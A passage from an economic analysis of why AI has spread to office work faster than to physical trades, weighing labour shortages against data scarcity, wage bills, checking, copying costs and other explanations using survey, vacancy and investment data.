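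Specialist companies are easier to compare. The table lists a large investment round in each of five fields, using the amounts the companies announced.

| Company | Field | Date | Raised | Company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driverless vehicles | February 2026 | $16 billion | $126 billion |
| Figure | Humanoid robots | September 2025 | More than $1 billion | $39 billion |
| Anysphere | Programming tools | November 2025 | $2.3 billion | $29.3 billion |
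| Harvey | Legal work | December 2025 | $160 million | $8 billion |
| Hebbia | Documents in finance | July 2024 | $130 million | About $700 million |

Waymo raised a hundred times as much in one round as Harvey did. Of the three companies that serve offices, the one making programming tools raised far more than those in law and finance. Single rounds are a crude guide to whole fields, and a large sum can reflect how expensive a product is to develop rather than how close it is to working. Waymo has to pay for cars, depots and cleaning staff, whereas Harvey builds on other companies' models.

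The premise that AI development has gone first to professional work is therefore only partly right. Businesses use AI mostly in offices, especially in software. Developers of driverless vehicles and robots have also had plenty of money, but they lack products that many employers can use.

### Do industries with more vacancies use more AI?

If labour shortages drive AI adoption, industries with high vacancy rates should be heavy users of AI. The table compares AI use, from the Census Bureau and Garcia Luna, with vacancy rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The AI figures date from between November 2025 and May 2026, after the earlier vacancy rates and before the later ones.

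| Industry | Firms using AI | Vacancy rate, September 2025 | Vacancy rate, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Professional services | Nearly 40% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Health care | About 20% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Retail | About 14% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Manufacturing | About 12% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Transport | Under 10% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
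| Hotels and restaurants | Under 10% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| Construction | Under 10% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Across the nine industries, AI use had almost no relationship to vacancy rates. The correlation between the two rankings was close to zero in both years, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Hotels and restaurants had the highest vacancy rate in September 2025 but were among the lightest users of AI. The information industry was among the heaviest users, with a vacancy rate slightly below the national average.

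This is a weak test because the categories are broad and do not match perfectly. The vacancy rate for professional services, for instance, also covers temporary staff, cleaners and security guards, who may account for many of the openings. Monthly rates also fluctuate, and the rate in the information sector rose from 2.8% in July 2026 to 4.1% two months later. AI might also have reduced vacancies in the industries that adopted it early, hiding an earlier link between vacancies and adoption. That could explain the low rate in information, but not why hotels and restaurants used so little AI despite having so many vacancies.

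Vacancies jumped in finance and professional services in October 2026, and Irwin notes that these fields are among the most vulnerable to AI. The jump cannot explain why they adopted AI, because they had already used it heavily for years. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs found industries with higher AI use tended to have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth. One would expect the opposite if AI went where workers were scarce, although AI may itself have caused some of the weakness.

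### What employers say about hiring

Surveys rarely ask firms whether trouble hiring led them to adopt AI. A 2019 Census survey of more than 300,000 firms came fairly close. It asked about AI, robots and other advanced technologies, and Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that automating workers' tasks was one of several motives for adopting them. But firms would give that answer whether they wanted to save on wages or could not find workers.

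The reasons firms give for using AI may also be a poor guide to what happens next. According to TechInformed, a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons did not consistently match later results in their industries.

Firms that do not plan to use AI most often say it does not apply to their business, according to Garcia Luna. About a fifth have safety concerns, and a similar share do not know enough about what AI can do. A building firm that sees no use for AI will not buy it just because it has three vacancies. This fits the economic theory that labour scarcity encourages automation only of tasks a machine can do.

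About 96% of the firms that used AI told the Census Bureau that it had not changed their number of employees over six months. This fits the shortage argument, because software that covers an empty post leaves headcount unchanged, but it would also fit if AI had done very little. Some evidence suggests the second explanation is closer to the truth. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 10.1% of AI-using firms had replaced an employee's task with AI, compared with 16.1% that had replaced older software or equipment.

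*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on jobs or productivity over the past three years, but on average they predicted that over the next three it would raise their firm's output by 0.8% and cut its employment by 0.7%. Their employees expected employment to grow by 0.5%. If executives wanted AI only for work that nobody was available to do, output would rise and employment would not need to fall, but they seem to expect about half of the gain in output per worker to come from having fewer staff.

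An experiment with German tax advisers comes closer to the question, since it covers office work in which employers have had trouble hiring for years. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, emailed every licensed tax adviser in the country between November 2024 and April 2025. The advisers estimated how much of four tax jobs a machine could do. Some of them, chosen at random, then saw estimates from the research institute of Germany's employment agency:

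| Job | Share of core tasks a machine could do |
|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% |
| Tax adviser | 62% |
| Auditor | 57% |

Most employers had guessed too low. Those who saw the institute's figures became more interested in adopting AI and expected higher revenue and profits, but did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people. The researchers also matched firms to their online job adverts and found no change in the adverts.

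This result may still fit the shortage argument, because a firm with more clients than it can serve may want both the software and more clerks. Otherwise, an employer who has struggled for years to find clerks might be expected to stop advertising for them after learning that software could do all their core tasks. German tax advisers mostly charge fees from a fixed schedule, so AI raises their revenue mainly by letting each clerk handle more clients. Brüll and colleagues think the employers had this in mind, in which case AI would ease a shortage without filling any vacancies.

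The experiment cannot show which of these readings is right, because it varied employers' beliefs about automation and not how hard it was to hire. If the information had raised interest in AI more in towns where clerks were scarce, that would be good evidence for the shortage argument. The institute's estimates are also a reason to be cautious about forecasts, because firms were still looking for clerks even though the institute had rated clerks' work as fully automatable, largely with ordinary accounting software.

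### Moravec's paradox and AI exposure

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could already play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old child. The observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been getting better at seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent and people are not especially good at it, so a machine has less to match.

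Schaal turned this into an index of AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, started from a US government database of about 19,000 work tasks. Three AI models gave each task a mark from 0 to 2 on four factors, and a higher mark means that the task should be easier to automate:

- **Performance variance (PV).** People differ enormously at mathematics, but nearly everyone can pick a potato peeler out of a drawer. Wide differences suggest a skill that evolved recently.
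- **Tacit knowledge (TK).** Some skills are hard to put into words, so they are hard to teach to a machine.
- **Data abundance (DA).** A model can learn more easily from work that leaves plenty of digital records.
- **Algorithmic gap (AG).** The human brain learns some things from far fewer examples than a neural network needs.

An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks, with a weight *w* of 2 for core tasks and 1 for others:

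E = Σ w × (PV + TK + DA + AG)/4 ÷ Σ w

Suppose an electrician had only two tasks. Pulling cable through a wall is a core task with marks of 0, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 0.25. Writing a quote is a lesser task with marks of 1, 1, 2 and 2, an average of 1.5. The core task counts twice, so the electrician's exposure is (2 × 0.25 + 1.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.67 out of 2.

| Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
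|---|---|
| Online merchants | Riggers, who move heavy loads |
| Logistics analysts | Power-line installers and repairers |
| Graphic designers | Rock splitters in quarries |
| Market research analysts | Repairers of furnace linings |
| Pharmacy technicians | Oilfield labourers |

Among broad job categories, management, science and engineering are the most exposed to AI, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. Better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed, but Schaal finds that well-paid workers also have more tacit knowledge, which should protect them.

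Some of these results are fragile. Pharmacy technicians probably do not belong in the top five. The three models' marks differed more for them than for any other occupation, and the weakest model tended to give high marks to any occupation with "technician" in its title. That model also produced usable marks for only about 60% of tasks.

A more basic limitation is that Schaal built data abundance and evolution into the scores, so construction's low ranking cannot show that either of them explains why AI is rare on building sites. The closest check is a correlation of 0.72 with a well-known earlier index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which estimated how much time language models could save on each task. But Eloundou's team also used an AI model for some of its ratings.

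Exposure indexes have also changed a great deal over time. Schaal's index is negatively correlated with three from before ChatGPT, so occupations that once looked safe now look exposed, and vice versa. Exposure is also a poor substitute for data on use. Bick and colleagues found that it explains only some of the differences in AI use between occupations.

### The Remote Labor Index

Work done entirely on a computer has become much more feasible for AI within about a year. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architecture, data analysis and game design, which took professionals about 29 hours each on average. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

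In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 41.3%, more than 16 times the earlier rate. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

The index leaves out projects in which the freelancer has to discuss the work with the client along the way, so it misses much of what professionals do. Someone also has to check all of an agent's projects if it fails on most of them. Even so, the increase matters for the shortage argument because it shows AI improving quickly at freelance design and data work, which has no obvious shortage of workers. A client can post a job online and choose among applicants from dozens of countries.

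### Six explanations for the lead of office work

AI's early lead in offices has at least six possible explanations, none of which requires a labour shortage. Their predictions differ, so some can be tested against each other.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Text is plentiful and data on physical action is scarce | AI reaches low-paid office jobs before well-paid manual ones |
| Professionals' wage bills are larger | AI goes to the occupations with the most pay to save |
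| Software copies cheaply, while firms buy machines one by one | Machines spread slowly even after they work |
| People can check an office draft before it does harm | Physical tasks with harmless mistakes go early too |
| Customers in the trades are small and scattered | Large warehouses and builders adopt as fast as large offices |
| Developers know office work best | Software comes first, and robots attract little effort |

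Developers' familiarity with office work cannot explain why robots have progressed slowly. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, 13 years before ChatGPT, and investors have since spent tens of billions of dollars on driverless vehicles. In 2019 OpenAI showed a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, but it later closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, said that a lack of data had held the work back.

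Familiarity may still help to explain why software is ahead of law and finance. Programmers who build a coding tool can use it themselves and see at once where it fails. This explanation is hard to test because code is also plentiful online, programmers are well paid, and a computer can check much of their work automatically. Law offers a partial comparison, since it also has well-paid staff and plentiful text. Garcia Luna reports that firms use AI less in legal and compliance work, and suggests that the need for expert judgement and the risk of liability make them cautious. This favours easy checking over plentiful text as the reason for software's lead, but it does not rule out familiarity.

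Firm size explains little of the gap in AI use between industries. In the Census Bureau's winter survey, 17% of firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI, compared with 30% of firms with at least 250. Most firms are small in nearly every industry, so construction would be close to 17% if only size mattered, but its share is well below that. Size may be starting to matter more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the share had risen to 40.7% among the largest firms by October, compared with 23.8% among those with 20 to 49 employees.

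Warehousing is an even clearer case, because Amazon is a single huge customer that develops its own robots and wants to automate three-quarters of its operations, yet people still pick most of its orders. The explanation is more convincing for home repairs, where a company selling a wiring robot would have to reach thousands of small contractors.

**Wage bills** are not consistently larger in professional work. Each wage bill in the table is median pay multiplied by the number of jobs, using BLS figures for 2024 or 2025 and, for truck drivers, the approximate number of employees.

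| Occupation | Jobs | Median pay | Approximate wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labourers and material movers | 6.9 million | $38,220 | $264 billion |
| Software developers and testers | 1.9 million | $131,450 | $250 billion |
| Lawyers | 0.86 million | $151,160 | $130 billion |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 2 million | $57,440 | $115 billion |
| Electricians | 0.82 million | $63,190 | $52 billion |

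In total, American employers pay about as much to people who move goods by hand as to software developers, and nearly as much to truck drivers as to lawyers, so total pay cannot explain why AI reached programmers first. As the theory of automation suggests, pay per job matters more to a company choosing what to develop, but only if the company can make the product work.

Pay can influence which office jobs AI companies pursue, but it does not explain why AI is coming to offices before warehouses and power lines. American customer service representatives earned a median of $42,830 in 2024, about the same as people who move goods by hand for transport and warehousing firms. Yet Goldman Sachs already sees AI reducing employment in customer service, along with marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs. Power-line installers earn about 50% more than graphic designers, but no machine on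 sale does their work.

**Checking before harm** explains driving and office use of AI better than it explains picking. In driving, a mistake at 65 miles an hour leaves no time for a review. In offices, two-thirds of the firms using AI told the Census Bureau that it only assisted with tasks, so a person presumably still saw the result. But a robot that drops a potato peeler back into its compartment does no harm, and a camera can detect the mistake at once. Robots still have not taken over picking, so safety is not the main obstacle there.

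**Copying costs** slow the spread of machines even once they work. The first industrial robot started work in 1961, and 60 years later only 12% of American factories used robots, according to Goldschlag. The share of American workers using computers took 13 years, from 1984 to 1997, to rise from a quarter to half. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, a quarter of businesses were using generative AI. These figures measure different things, but the difference in speed is large. Aurora can copy its driving software in minutes, but each copy needs a truck, and its supplier was aiming to equip about 20 trucks a week.

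However, the low cost of copying software cannot explain why a technology does not yet work. A robot that can't find a fault in an old house would be no more useful if contractors could download its software for free.

**Scarce data** explains this better than anything else on the list. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 language model on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A person would need more than 80,000 years to read them at 250 words a minute without sleep. In the same year, the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its first general robot model on about 10,000 hours of recorded robot movement, which is just over a year. By November 2025 another company, Generalist AI, had 270,000 hours, or about 31 years. The comparison is rough, because an hour of robot video contains much more raw information than an hour of reading. But there is no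 large, ready-made store of robot data like the text on the internet, so someone has to operate the machines and record what happens.

An industry can use a lot of digital technology and still lack the data AI needs. Makers of cars, trains and aircraft are highly digital, but the OECD's *How do different sectors engage with AI* (2025) found that they had relatively little exposure to AI and few AI patents. Driving is the exception among physical jobs, because test vehicles record millions of miles and the software only has to steer, brake and accelerate. AI has also gone further in driving, on public roads, than in any other physical job, despite the danger.

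It is not yet clear whether robots lag because data is scarce or because, as Moravec suggested, seeing and handling things are harder problems in themselves. Either would explain the lag, and an evolved brain may need fewer examples precisely because the problem is hard. In late 2025, the company Generalist AI was adding about 10,000 hours of recordings a week. If robots' errors keep falling as such collections grow, as language models' errors did with more text, data was probably the main obstacle. If robots still fumble in unfamiliar houses after thousands of years' worth of recordings, Moravec's explanation will look stronger, and electricians will have less reason to fear companies that can afford to collect so much data.
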